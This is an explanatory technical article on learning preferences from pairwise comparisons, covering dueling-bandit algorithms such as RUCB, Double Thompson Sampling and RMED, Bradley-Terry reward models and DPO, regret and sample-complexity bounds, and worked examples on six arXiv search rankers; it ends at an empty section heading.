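# Learning preferences from pairwise comparisons without a reward model: dueling bandits, augmented feedback and sample efficiency

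## What does it mean to learn preferences from pairwise comparisons?

Learning preferences from pairwise comparisons means finding out what people like best by showing them two things at a time and recording which one they pick. The things may be search results, dishes, product designs or a language model's answers to a question. A dueling bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly picks a pair, gets an answer, and uses all the answers so far to pick the next pair. Some dueling bandits work from the comparisons alone. Others fit a reward model, which gives each option a single score, and rely on those scores. Using a reward model usually reduces the number of comparisons needed, but it can give misleading results if no set of scores fits people's choices.

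### Why compare, and where the dueling bandit came from

The term "bandit" predates dueling bandits and comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe the standard problem as a gambler facing a row of slot machines, and the literature still calls the options "arms". The gambler puts each coin into one machine and sees only what that machine pays. Staying with the machine that has paid best so far (exploitation) risks missing a better one, while trying the others (exploration) costs coins. The original motive, in 1933, was to decide which of several treatments the next patient in a medical trial should get.

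That set-up needs a number after every pull, but often there is no sensible number to give. Two diners who like a soup equally may rate it 4 and 3 out of 5. In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (2009), Yue, Broder and colleagues give taste, product attractiveness and the perceived quality of search results as cases where ratings have no natural scale but people can easily say which of two options they prefer. Each comparison provides less information than a rating would, because it doesn't show how much better the winner was or whether both options were poor.

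Their main example was a search engine. A company installs a search system on its internal network with several built-in rankers, meaning formulas that put documents in order for a query, and needs to find the ranker that suits its documents. Employees will not fill in questionnaires, but they do click. A technique called interleaving mixes the results of two rankers into one list, so that each search is a duel and the clicks indicate which ranker the user prefers. Users who get results from a bad ranker are worse off during the test itself, so the system should drop bad rankers fast. That requirement made this a bandit problem rather than simply a survey. Bengs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, point out that the name "dueling bandits" has since spread to almost any bandit problem with pairwise answers.

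### The preference matrix

Suppose there are K options, and let p(i,j) be the probability that option i wins when someone compares it with option j. One of the two must win, so p(i,j) + p(j,i) = 1, and p(i,i) is set to 1/2. (If the person may call a tie, a common fix is to give each option half a point.) The table of these probabilities is the *preference matrix*. Option i *beats* option j if p(i,j) is above 1/2.

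The algorithm does not know the matrix and can only sample from it. The basic theory assumes that the probabilities stay fixed and that each answer is independent of earlier ones. This is an idealisation, because people tire and change their minds. The theory also does not depend on where the randomness comes from. A value of 0.55 could describe one person who wavers or a crowd in which 55% firmly prefer option i.

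The running example is a small matrix of real data. Yue and Joachims (2011), in *Beat the Mean Bandit*, ran interleaving experiments with six rankers in the full-text search engine of arXiv.org, the archive of scientific preprints. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, tidied the results into the matrix below. Each entry is the probability that the ranker in that row beats the ranker in that column. The missing half follows by subtraction. For example, ranker 2 beats ranker 1 with probability 1 − 0.55 = 0.45.

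| | Ranker 2 | Ranker 3 | Ranker 4 | Ranker 5 | Ranker 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ranker 1** | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| **Ranker 2** | | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| **Ranker 3** | | | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| **Ranker 4** | | | | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| **Ranker 5** | | | | | 0.51 |

The margins are thin. Even the best ranker against the worst wins only 61 times in 100.

### Which option is the best one?

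When payoffs are numerical, the best option is the one with the highest average payoff, but pairwise comparisons allow several definitions of "best", and which option is best depends on the definition used.

The most common choice is the **Condorcet winner**, the option that beats every other option. Ranker 1 is the Condorcet winner here because every entry in its row is above one half. But some matrices have no Condorcet winner. Bengs and colleagues give a three-option case in which option 1 beats option 2, option 2 beats option 3, and option 3 beats option 1, each with probability 0.6. Such a cycle can arise even when every user ranks the options consistently. If a third of users rank three options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

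How often such cycles occur in practice seems to depend heavily on the users. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) drew random subsets from 136 rankers that Microsoft had released and simulated users looking for general information on a broad topic. The share of subsets with a Condorcet winner fell steeply as the subsets grew. Komiyama and colleagues used the same 136 rankers with a different click model, for users who want one particular page, and estimated the chance of a Condorcet winner at above 90%.

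The **Copeland winner** is the option that beats the largest number of others. At least one always exists, though several may tie, as all three do in the cycle above. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is also the Copeland winner.

The **Borda winner** has the highest Borda score, which is an option's average probability of beating another option drawn at random. Ranker 1 scores 0.572, ranker 2 scores 0.546 and ranker 6 comes last at 0.444. (An earlier version of *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) includes the option's match with itself in the average, which changes the scores but not their order.) A Borda winner also always exists, though it may be tied. It need not be the Condorcet winner, because an option that narrowly beats every other can score lower than one that loses a single close match and wins the rest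 by wide margins.

Dudík and colleagues define the **von Neumann winner** as a lottery over options, with probabilities chosen so that an option drawn from it has at least an even chance against any opponent. In the three-option cycle, the lottery gives each option probability one third. They prove that every preference matrix has a von Neumann winner by treating the matrix as a game in which two players each name an option and the duel decides who gains. The game is symmetric, so its value is zero, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a mixed strategy, or lottery, that does not lose on average to any option. If a Condorcet winner exists, the lottery puts all its weight on that option.

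These definitions can select entirely different options. Dudík and colleagues construct five options of which the fourth beats three of the others, more than any rival does, and also has the highest Borda score. The von Neumann winner gives that option no weight and instead spreads its weight evenly over the first three, a mixture that beats the fourth about 52% of the time. They prefer the von Neumann winner partly because adding copies of an option does not distort it. Adding ten duplicates of a weak option does distort Borda scores, because whichever option does best against the weak one gains score without having improved. Complete disagreement was rare on the Microsoft rankers, where the von Neumann winner gave weight to at least one Copeland winner in over 99.9% of the matrices they sampled.

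### Regret and sample complexity

There are two standard measures of an algorithm's performance. The first, regret, measures how far the options shown to people during learning fall short of the best one. Let \* be the best option, taken here to be the Condorcet winner. The shortfall of option i is p(\*,i) − 1/2, the margin by which \* would beat it. The **average regret** of a round is the mean shortfall of the two options shown, and the algorithm's regret is the total over all rounds.

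On the arXiv matrix, a duel between rankers 5 and 6 incurs a regret of 0.11, because ranker 1 beats each of them with probability 0.61, which is 0.11 above even odds. A duel between rankers 1 and 6 incurs half that, 0.055. Only a duel between ranker 1 and itself has zero regret, but it provides no information. The rules allow it so that an algorithm can commit to an option once it has finished exploring.

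**Weak regret** counts only the shortfall of the better of the two options shown, so the duel between rankers 1 and 6 adds no regret. This suits cases where the person keeps whichever option they prefer. For example, a diner offered two dishes has no regret if one of them is the best dish. "Strong regret" has several definitions. Yue and colleagues used it for the sum of the two shortfalls, Bengs and colleagues use it for the larger one, and others use it for the average. Below, "regret" without an adjective means the average.

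Sample complexity is the number of comparisons an algorithm needs before it can stop and name an option that is good enough, with a stated probability of being right. The usual requirement is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the best option beats the named one by a margin of no more than ε. On the arXiv matrix with ε = 0.05, naming ranker 2, 3 or 4 would count as success, but with ε = 0.03 only ranker 1 would. Every comparison counts equally, however bad the options, so sample complexity suits work with paid annotators in a laboratory, while regret suits a live service where customers see the options being compared.

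### The route through a reward model

The other way to use comparisons is to assume that each option has a hidden score and that the scores explain the answers. It has three steps: collect comparisons, fit the scores to them, then look for options with high scores.

The assumption in the middle step is nearly always the **Bradley-Terry model**. If s(i) is the score of option i, then

p(i,j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j)))).

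The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the lead grows. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. K options therefore have K − 1 free parameters, while the full preference matrix has K(K − 1)/2, one for each pair. For six options, that is 5 parameters instead of 15.

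The usual way to fit the scores is maximum likelihood: choose the scores that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. In practice this means maximising the sum, over all comparisons, of

log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(winner) − s(loser)))) ].

Each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, and the change is larger when the current scores made the result look unlikely. With only two options, the solution is simple. If option i won 55 of 100 duels, the fitted gap between the scores is log(55/45), or about 0.20. With more options, a computer improves the scores step by step, and it cannot get stuck at a worse solution because the log-likelihood has a single peak. An option that never loses has an infinite best-fitting score, so people usually add a small penalty on large scores to keep it finite.

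A language model has too many possible responses to a prompt to list, so a neural network computes the score from the prompt and the response. Fitting adjusts the network's weights to maximise the same sum. The network can then score responses that no person has compared. In the last step, reinforcement learning replaces the sorting used for a fixed list of options. It trains the language model to produce responses that score highly, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

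Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, but computes each response's score from the ratio of its probability under the language model to its probability under a fixed reference model.

DPO also shows why the term "model-free" is confusing. In reinforcement learning, it means that a method does not learn to predict how its environment will respond to an action. Here, it means that a method makes no parametric assumption about preferences, such as that scores generate them. A common way to train language models is to fit a Bradley-Terry reward model and then improve the language model against it by trial and error. This is model-free in the reinforcement-learning sense but not in the sense used here. DPO isn't model-free in the sense used here either, even though it has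 no separate reward model.

### Six rankers and the Bradley-Terry model

No choice of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces the arXiv matrix exactly. Ranker 1 beats ranker 2 with probability 0.55, so ranker 1 would need the higher score. Under Bradley-Terry, the probability of winning rises with the difference in scores, so ranker 1 would also have to beat ranker 4 more often than ranker 2 does. But in the matrix, ranker 1 beats ranker 4 with probability 0.54, while ranker 2 beats ranker 4 with probability 0.55.

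The argument assumes only that the logistic function is increasing, so replacing it with another increasing function would not help. The rankers violate a more general property called strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if i beats j and j beats k, then i beats k by at least the larger of those two margins. Bradley-Terry always has this property, as Yue and colleagues note. Under the model, the odds also multiply along a chain, so if ranker 1 beats ranker 2 55% of the time and ranker 2 beats ranker 4 55% of the time, ranker 1 should beat ranker 4 about 60% of the time, not 54%.

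A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters gives the true probabilities. Whether Bradley-Terry is misspecified for arXiv's actual users is less certain than the algebra suggests, because the probabilities in the table are estimates. In Yue and Joachims's original table, ranker 2's probability of beating ranker 4 is 0.56 in one cell and 0.54 in the mirror-image cell, though the two should agree. Komiyama and colleagues averaged them to get 0.55. Had they used 0.54, rankers 1 and 2 would have tied against ranker 4. Bradley-Terry also rules out a tie, but a tie is weaker evidence against it. Reliably distinguishing 0.54 from 0.55 takes roughly 20,000 comparisons of each pair, and the printed table has no error bars.

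There are other violations. Ranker 4 beats ranker 5 at 0.54 and ranker 5 beats ranker 6 at 0.51, yet rankers 4 and 6 tie. Judging by ranker 3's result against ranker 4 and ranker 4's against ranker 5, ranker 3 should beat ranker 5 about 58% of the time, but the figure in the table is 51%. Yue and Joachims treat the table as evidence that real preferences break strong transitivity. They may well be right, but without knowing the sampling error it is hard to tell how much of the pattern is noise. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the whole matrix, with every pair weighted equally, still fits fairly closely. It puts ranker 1 first, and its error is below 0.04 for every entry. Whether errors of that size matter depends on how the scores are used.

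Komiyama and colleagues tested their algorithms on simulated answers drawn from this matrix, treating its entries as exact, so the Bradley-Terry model is certainly wrong for those answers.

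## How does a dueling-bandit algorithm choose pairs and learn from the answers?

A dueling bandit that doesn't use scores chooses pairs based only on a table of past results, which records how often each pair of options has been compared and which one won. The main algorithms favour pairs whose result could still change which option comes out best, because comparing all pairs equally often would mean asking mostly about options that have already lost badly. They differ in how they measure that uncertainty.

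### Relative Upper Confidence Bound, one round at a time

*Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2014) adapts a standard method for slot-machine bandits, which treats each machine as being as good as the data still allow. Its algorithm, RUCB, treats each entry of the preference matrix as being as high as the data still allow. Round t goes as follows.

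1. For every pair, compute the upper confidence bound u(i,j) = w(i,j)/n(i,j) + √(α ln t / n(i,j)), where w(i,j) is the number of times option i has beaten option j and n(i,j) is the number of times they have met.
2. Put option i in the pool if u(i,j) is at least 1/2 against every other option j. The pool holds the options that could still be the Condorcet winner.
3. Draw a champion from the pool at random. If the pool contains a "favourite", that option becomes champion with probability 1/2 and the others share the rest equally.
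4. Take as challenger the option with the highest upper bound against the champion. The champion's bound against itself counts as exactly 1/2.
5. Show the pair and add the answer to the table.

The square-root term allows for chance error in the observed win rate. It shrinks as a pair is compared more often and grows slowly with t while the pair is not compared. The guarantees hold only if the constant α is above 1/2, and Zoghi and colleagues used 0.51. An option becomes the favourite when it is the only one left in the pool, and loses that status as soon as one of its own bounds drops below 1/2.

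This example of one round uses invented counts. The algorithm has already made 300 pairwise comparisons among options A, B and C, so t = 301 and α ln t is about 2.91.

| | Wins | Win rate | Allowance | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 58 of 100 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| B against A | 42 of 100 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| A against C | 56 of 80 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| C against A | 24 of 80 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
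| B against C | 66 of 120 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| C against B | 54 of 120 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

Option C is out of the pool, because even with the allowance it does not reach 1/2 against A. B is behind A but stays in, since a true win rate above 1/2 is still plausible. The champion is therefore A or B, with equal chances. Suppose the draw gives A. The candidates for challenger are B at 0.59, A itself at 0.50 and C at 0.49, so B gets the duel. (Had the draw given B, the challenger would have been A, and the person would have seen the same pair.)

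If the person picks B, its record against A becomes 43 of 101, and its upper bound rises only from 0.59 to 0.60. The allowance for A and C also grows slightly because t has increased. If A and C were never compared again, C would re-enter the pool in round 531. No elimination in RUCB is final, so an unlucky run of early answers cannot permanently exclude the best option.

An option can enter the pool easily because the bounds lean in its favour. The rule for choosing a challenger is deliberately stricter, and pairs a champion with itself only when every rival's upper bound against it has dropped below 1/2. RUCB therefore doesn't commit to A until it is almost certain that A beats each rival more than half the time.

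### How the regret bound fell from K² log T to K log T

Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013) published a first version under the same title. In that version, the algorithm had no favourite, and any member of the pool could be champion. They proved that the algorithm's regret over T rounds is at most of order K² log T, where K is the number of options.

The proof limits how often two losing options, i and j, can meet. When i is the champion and j the challenger, i's upper bound against j is at least 1/2, and j's upper bound against i is at least as high as the true winner's upper bound against i. With high probability, the winner's bound is at least 1/2 + Δ(i), where Δ(i) is the margin by which the winner beats i. The lower end of i's interval against j is therefore at most 1/2 − Δ(i), so the interval must be at least Δ(i) wide. Its width is 2√(α ln t / n(i,j)), which drops below Δ(i) once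 the pair has met more than 4α ln t / Δ(i)² times. Each pair can therefore meet only on the order of log T times, and the K² term arises because there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs.

The favourite removes most of those pairs from the sum. With high probability, RUCB eventually compares the true winner with itself. This can happen only when every rival's bound against the winner is below 1/2, which leaves all the rivals out of the pool and makes the winner the favourite. The winner stays the favourite because its own bounds stay above 1/2, so it has at least an even chance of being champion in each later round. From then on, two losing options can be compared only between the winner's duels, and on average this happens at most about once before the winner's next duel. The winner has K − 1 rivals and needs order log T duels with each, so the total is of order K log T. With 100 options, the part of the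 bound that grows with time now depends on 99 pairs instead of 4,950.

The better bound still has a K² term. This term does not grow with T, but with many options and a short run it may leave the bound no better in practice. Zoghi and colleagues ran long simulations. They drew sets of 16, 32 and 64 rankers from LETOR, a public dataset for testing search engines, and ran 4.5 million rounds on each. RUCB ended with less than half the average regret of Condorcet SAVAGE, an earlier method that compares random pairs and drops an option once it has clearly lost to another.

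### Double Thompson Sampling

In the worked example, RUCB's rules guaranteed a comparison of A with B, although the data already favoured A. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) presents a method that makes such checks at random instead. It uses Thompson sampling, which randomly draws win probabilities that are plausible given the data and then acts as if they were true.

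For each pair, the algorithm keeps a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of p(i,j) that narrows as answers come in. Its parameters are wins plus one and losses plus one. To choose the first option, the algorithm draws one value from every curve, which gives a complete plausible preference matrix, and picks the option that beats the most others in it. To choose the second, it makes fresh draws for each option's chance of beating the first and picks the option with the highest value, again counting the first option's chance against itself as 1/2. The second set of draws has to be independent of the first, which lets the same option come up twice and makes the regret easier to analyse.

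With the counts in the table, the sampled probability that B beats A is above 1/2 about 6% of the time. A is therefore the first choice in roughly 95 rounds out of 100, and in about 94% of those no rival's sampled probability of beating A is above 1/2, so A is the second choice too. Overall, about nine rounds in ten compare A with itself, and nearly all the rest compare A with B. This leads to much less regret than RUCB if A is the best option, and the occasional A–B duels will eventually reveal the mistake if it isn't.

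Wu and Liu kept confidence bounds as a check on each choice. The first option must be among those that would beat the most rivals if every win probability equaled its upper bound, and the second must not have already clearly beaten the first. They justify the first check with an extreme case in which option 1 beats every other option with probability 0.501, while option 2 always beats every option except option 1. With ten options, option 2 wins those eight matches in practically every drawn matrix, while option 1 wins only about half of its nine. Option 2 would therefore remain the first choice for a very long time without the check. The check rules it out once its upper bound against option 1 falls below 1/2, though at a margin of 0.001 that still takes millions of duels. Wu and Liu concede that the Borda winner may be the more sensible goal in such a case, and the check seldom had any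 effect in their experiments.

They also tested the algorithm on two sets of five rankers from the Microsoft data. In the set with a Condorcet winner, it had lower regret than every other algorithm they tried, including RUCB and RMED. In the other set, three rankers tied as Copeland winners, and the basic version kept switching among them. A variant that breaks ties by estimated regret did better on that set.

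### Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence

RUCB judges each pair separately. Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence (RMED), which Komiyama and colleagues introduced alongside the arXiv matrix, adds up all the evidence against an option. For option i, it computes

I(i) = Σ n(i,j) × d(i,j),

where the sum runs over the opponents against which i has won half its duels or fewer. If p is i's observed win rate against j, then d(i,j) = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)). This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the observed rate and an even match. It is zero at p = 1/2 and grows as the record gets worse. Komiyama and colleagues treat exp(−I(i)) as the "likelihood" that option i is the Condorcet winner.

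In the example, A leads both its matches, so I(A) = 0 and its likelihood is 1. B trails only A, which gives I(B) = 1.29 and a likelihood of 0.28. C trails both A and B. Its record against A contributes 6.58 and its record against B contributes 0.60, so I(C) = 7.18 and its likelihood is below 0.001.

An option remains a candidate while its I exceeds the smallest I by no more than ln t, plus an optional allowance that depends only on K. Here ln t is 5.71, so without the allowance A and B are candidates and C is not. RMED takes the candidates in turn and usually compares each with the option that has the smallest I. If the candidate leads that option but not every other option, RMED instead picks the option with the best record against the candidate. A leads every match and has the smallest I, so RMED compares it with itself. While the counts look like this, RMED alternates between comparing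 A with A and B with A.

The current leader is not always the best opponent for testing a weak option. Komiyama and colleagues give a matrix in which option 1 beats each of three others with probability 0.6, while option 2 beats option 3, option 3 beats option 4, and option 4 beats option 2, each with probability 0.9. Comparing option 3 with option 2 shows that option 3 is not the winner in far fewer duels than comparing it with option 1. A second version, RMED2, estimates which opponent rules out each option at the least regret, and in the long run its regret approaches the lowest that any reliable algorithm can achieve. The refinement makes no difference for the six arXiv rankers, because ranker 1 is the opponent that rules out each of the others at the least regret.

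### What each method assumes

The earliest algorithms assumed much more structure in the preferences. Interleaved Filter, from the 2009 paper in which Yue and colleagues defined the problem, picks a candidate at random and compares it with every remaining option in turn. It drops any option that is clearly worse than the candidate. When an option proves clearly better, it becomes the new candidate, and the more efficient version of the algorithm also drops every option that was losing to the old candidate, even narrowly. Dropping those options is reasonable only if losing to the old candidate is good evidence of losing to the new one. Interleaved Filter therefore assumes that the options have a total order, with no cycles, and that strong stochastic transitivity holds. It also assumes a "stochastic triangle inequality", which says that if i beats j and j beats k, then i's margin over k is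 at most the sum of the other two margins.

Beat the Mean, the 2011 successor by Yue and Joachims, compares the option with the fewest duels so far with a random member of the remaining set. It removes the option with the worst average once that average is clearly below the best one, and deletes that option's past duels from the others' records. The algorithm still assumes the triangle inequality and a total order, but it relaxes transitivity. For options j and k, where j ranks above k, the best option's margin over k may be smaller than its margin over j, or than j's margin over k, by up to a factor of γ, which the user has to supply. Yue and Joachims put γ at 1.5 for their six rankers and thought it would typically be close to 1. This looks optimistic, because Zoghi and colleagues measured 4.85 for 16 rankers and 47.3 for 64 on the LETOR data. The regret bound contains γ to the seventh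 power, so even 4.85 multiplies it by more than 60,000. Setting γ too low can be even worse, because the algorithm may then settle on the Borda winner instead of the Condorcet winner.

Both methods also require T, the number of rounds, in advance. They explore until one option is left and then pair that option with itself for the remaining rounds. RUCB needs neither T nor γ, and it assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists, not that the options have a total order. In the real data of the LETOR set, more than 97% of subsets of rankers of any size had a Condorcet winner, while the share with a total order fell rapidly as the subsets grew. A single cycle among mediocre rankers is enough to rule out a total order, even though it doesn't affect the winner.

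Like RUCB, RMED assumes that a Condorcet winner exists. If there is none, every option in RUCB's pool eventually drops out because some opponent beats it. RUCB then picks its champion at random and may never settle. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) introduced two algorithms that look for a Copeland winner, which always exists.

Copeland Confidence Bound (CCB) counts, for each option, how many rivals it could still be beating according to its upper bounds, and picks an option with the highest count. It then picks an opponent whose match with that option is still undecided, preferring one that clearly beat it at an earlier stage. Scalable Copeland Bandits (SCB) reduces the problem to an ordinary multi-armed bandit. To pull option i, it picks a random opponent, repeats the duel until the better option is clear, and returns a reward of 1 if that is option i and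 0 if not. SCB wastes duels on close matches between poor options, but it avoids CCB's K² term, which can be large. Zoghi and colleagues note that the search engine Bing ran 200 experiments at a time, and that with so many options K log T would stay insignificant next to K² until the number of duels exceeded the age of the universe in nanoseconds.

| Algorithm | What it assumes about preferences | Regret over T rounds, at most of order |
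|---|---|---|
| Interleaved Filter | Total order, strong transitivity, triangle inequality | K log T |
| Beat the Mean | Total order, relaxed transitivity with known γ, triangle inequality | γ⁷ K log T |
| Condorcet SAVAGE | Condorcet winner | K² log T |
| RUCB (2014), RMED | Condorcet winner | K log T |
| Double Thompson Sampling | No ties | K² log T; usually K log T + K² log log T |
| CCB | No ties | K² + K log T |
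| SCB | No ties | K log K log T |

The last two bounds treat the number of Copeland winners, and the number of matches each one loses, as small constants. "No ties" means no two options are exactly evenly matched. Rankers 4 and 6 in the arXiv matrix break this condition. Zoghi and colleagues reasonably consider exact ties unlikely between complex systems, but a near-tie satisfies the condition and can still take a huge number of duels to resolve.

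A Condorcet winner is also a Copeland winner, so a Copeland method can find it. But an algorithm that knows a Condorcet winner exists can make use of that knowledge. In the matrix with the three-way cycle, it can show that options 2, 3 and 4 each lose to something and conclude that option 1 is the winner, even if option 1 has hardly been in a duel. Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa (2016), in *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem*, use the same matrix to show that a Copeland algorithm cannot do this, because it has to check how many rivals option 1 beats. Their Copeland version of RMED reduces the disadvantage of not assuming a Condorcet winner. Averaged over sets of 16 Microsoft rankers, the constant in front of log T in its regret bound was about 730, compared with 880,000 for CCB. The gap in measured regret was much smaller than the gap between these guarantees, though in one ranker experiment its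 regret was still under a third of that of any other method tested.

### Low regret or few questions?

All these bounds concern regret, but someone learning a person's preferences usually wants to identify the best option with as few questions as possible. Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that a method for finding the best option can also keep regret low. The algorithm runs that method with an error probability of 1/T, then shows the chosen option for the remaining rounds. Each duel adds at most 1 to the regret, so the search adds no more regret than the number of comparisons it makes, and the small chance of a wrong choice adds only a constant.

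The reverse works less well. In the example, Double Thompson Sampling would spend about nine rounds in ten comparing A with itself while there was still a real chance that B was better. This is sensible for a search engine, because each of those rounds gives a user the ranker that is probably best, but in an interview, asking someone to choose between A and A wastes a question.

An algorithm built to find the best option also needs a rule for stopping, and it can use duels that a regret-minimising algorithm would avoid. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) gives a method that stops when it has proof either that one option beats every other or that every option but one loses to at least one other. The number of duels needed to settle a match is roughly proportional to one over the squared margin. In the four-option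 matrix with the cycle, the first proof requires settling three matches with margins of 0.1, while the second requires settling three with margins of 0.4, each of which takes about a sixteenth as many duels.

The indirect proof requires a strong opponent for each weak option, and finding one also takes questions. If only one option in a hundred clearly beats option i, the algorithm may have to try most of them. The method of Saad and colleagues searches for such an opponent for every remaining option, scores each option by how well it does, discards the lowest-scoring eighth, and repeats. If this produces no proof, the method starts again with more questions allowed. Up to logarithmic factors, no method can do better across the range of cases they study. However, the indirect proof saves no questions when the opponent that beats each option by the most is the winner itself, which is always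 true under strong stochastic transitivity and therefore under the Bradley-Terry model. So duels between losing options save questions mainly when preferences do not fit a single scale.

For preference elicitation, sample complexity is generally the better measure, because the main constraint is the person's time and patience. Not all papers use it. *Preference is More Than Comparisons* (Wang, Sun and Li, 2026) defines elicitation as finding the candidate that best fits a user's preferences, yet its formal objective is low cumulative regret, and it uses RUCB and Double Thompson Sampling to choose the pairs. Its problem statement also requires the two options in a question to differ, which, taken literally, means every question adds regret, even after the algorithm has found the best option. With a fixed number of questions, say 20, the aim should be to minimise the chance of naming the wrong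 option at the end.

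## Why does it need so many comparisons?

Twenty answers are too few for the algorithms above to separate good options from bad ones with much confidence, and several hundred may be too few as well. Part of the reason is statistical, since any algorithm needs many duels to tell which of two closely matched options is better. The other part is that there are many pairs, and these algorithms learn about each one separately.

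### The least evidence that rules out an option

Along with RMED, Komiyama and colleagues published a lower bound on the regret of any reliable algorithm, meaning one whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every preference matrix with a Condorcet winner. Without that condition there would be no bound, because a program that always pairs ranker 1 with itself has zero regret on the arXiv matrix, though it fails wherever another ranker is best.

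Let d(p) be the Kullback-Leibler divergence that RMED uses, computed from option i's true probability p of beating option j instead of its observed win rate. It measures how much evidence an average answer gives against the two options being evenly matched, and it reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when option i never wins.

To rule out option i, an algorithm has to establish that something beats it. Komiyama and colleagues prove that, in a long run of T rounds, i's duels with the options that beat it must supply total evidence of at least about ln T. If a single opponent j supplies all of it, that takes

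ln T / d(p(i,j)) comparisons.

Each of these duels adds regret of (Δ(i) + Δ(j))/2, where Δ(i) is the margin by which the Condorcet winner beats option i. Picking the cheapest opponent for each losing option and adding up the costs gives the lower bound on total regret for large T:

ln T × Σ min [ (Δ(i) + Δ(j)) / (2 d(p(i,j))) ].

The sum runs over every option except the winner, and the minimum runs over the options j that beat i.

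With T = 10,000, ln T is 9.21, and the six arXiv rankers give these figures:

| | Probability of beating ranker 1 | Divergence | Comparisons with ranker 1 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ranker 2** | 0.45 | 0.0050 | 1,839 | 46.0 |
| **Ranker 3** | 0.45 | 0.0050 | 1,839 | 46.0 |
| **Ranker 4** | 0.46 | 0.0032 | 2,875 | 57.5 |
| **Ranker 5** | 0.39 | 0.0244 | 377 | 20.8 |
| **Ranker 6** | 0.39 | 0.0244 | 377 | 20.8 |

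Ruling out five rankers therefore takes about 7,300 comparisons, nearly three quarters of the run, and adds about 191 in regret. Showing random pairs for all 10,000 rounds would add 600. The theorem is exact only as T goes to infinity, but these numbers are a fairly good guide for long runs, since RMED's regret in simulations on this matrix eventually grew at the rate given by the formula.

The opponent that gives the least regret can require more duels. Ranker 2 beats ranker 4 slightly more often than ranker 1 does, so comparing ranker 4 with ranker 2 would take 1,839 duels, instead of 2,875 with ranker 1. But both rankers in those duels are inferior, so the regret would rise from 57.5 to about 83.

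### Why no algorithm can do better

Suppose an algorithm rules out ranker 2 after 920 duels with ranker 1, half the number in the table. Now imagine a second matrix, identical to the first except that ranker 2 narrowly beats ranker 1, making ranker 2 the Condorcet winner. The algorithm must infer which matrix it faces from the duel results alone.

Answers typical of the first matrix can also occur by chance under the second. After 920 duels, the probability of that is roughly exp(−920 × 0.0050), or 1 in 100. In those runs the algorithm drops the true winner and shows something worse for most of the remaining 9,000 rounds. A 1 in 100 chance of spoiling about 10,000 rounds means an average loss of 100 rounds. This is the square root of T, and the loss would keep growing at that rate in longer runs, which a reliable algorithm does not allow. With the full 1,839 duels, the probability falls to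 about 1 in 10,000 and the average loss to about one round. In their later paper on Copeland winners, Komiyama and colleagues state the general rule that the risk of being wrong about the winner must fall to about 1/t by round t. Because the risk falls exponentially with the number of duels, the algorithm needs a number of duels proportional to ln t.

Knowing in advance that the options have a consistent ranking does not lower the bound. The altered matrix can also have a consistent ranking, with option i moved to the top, so the algorithm still has to rule that matrix out. Reducing the number of comparisons in the long run requires assumptions about the sizes of the probabilities, such as those of the Bradley-Terry model, not just about which option beats which.

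### Close matches and one-bit answers

For small margins, the divergence is close to twice the squared margin. The number of comparisons needed is therefore about ln T / (2Δ²), so halving the margin quadruples it. With T = 10,000, ruling out an option that loses by a margin of 0.4 takes 25 comparisons. A margin of 0.1 takes 457, and 0.01 takes about 46,000, which is more than the total number of comparisons in the run.

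Even if option i never wins, the formula gives 9.21/0.69, or about 13 duels. A duel has two possible results, so its answer carries at most one bit of information, the amount in one fair coin toss, and it carries that much only when the match is completely one-sided. When ranker 2 meets ranker 1, the average answer provides about 0.007 bits of evidence that the match is uneven, so it takes about 138 such answers to equal one from a completely one-sided match.

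These figures are high partly because low regret over 10,000 rounds requires near-certainty. Just identifying the better of rankers 1 and 2 with 95% confidence takes about 270 comparisons, which is still a lot for one pair.

### Many pairs, few questions

With 100 options there are 4,950 pairs, so 200 comparisons can cover only about 4% of them. An algorithm does not need to settle every pair. If it already knew the best option, it could confirm this by settling only the 99 pairs that include that option. But 200 comparisons would allow only about two for each of those pairs.

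The algorithms in the previous section also learn nothing about one pair from another. If A has beaten B in 90 duels out of 100, and B has beaten C in 90 out of 100, RUCB's interval for A against C is still as wide as if there had been no duels. Wang and colleagues suggest that treating answers independently may be a key source of the inefficiency. That is plausible when there are many options and few questions, and there are ways to share evidence between pairs without a reward model. But treating answers independently can't explain all of the inefficiency, because the 270 comparisons for rankers 1 and 2 involve only one pair.

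### Why log T says little about a short run

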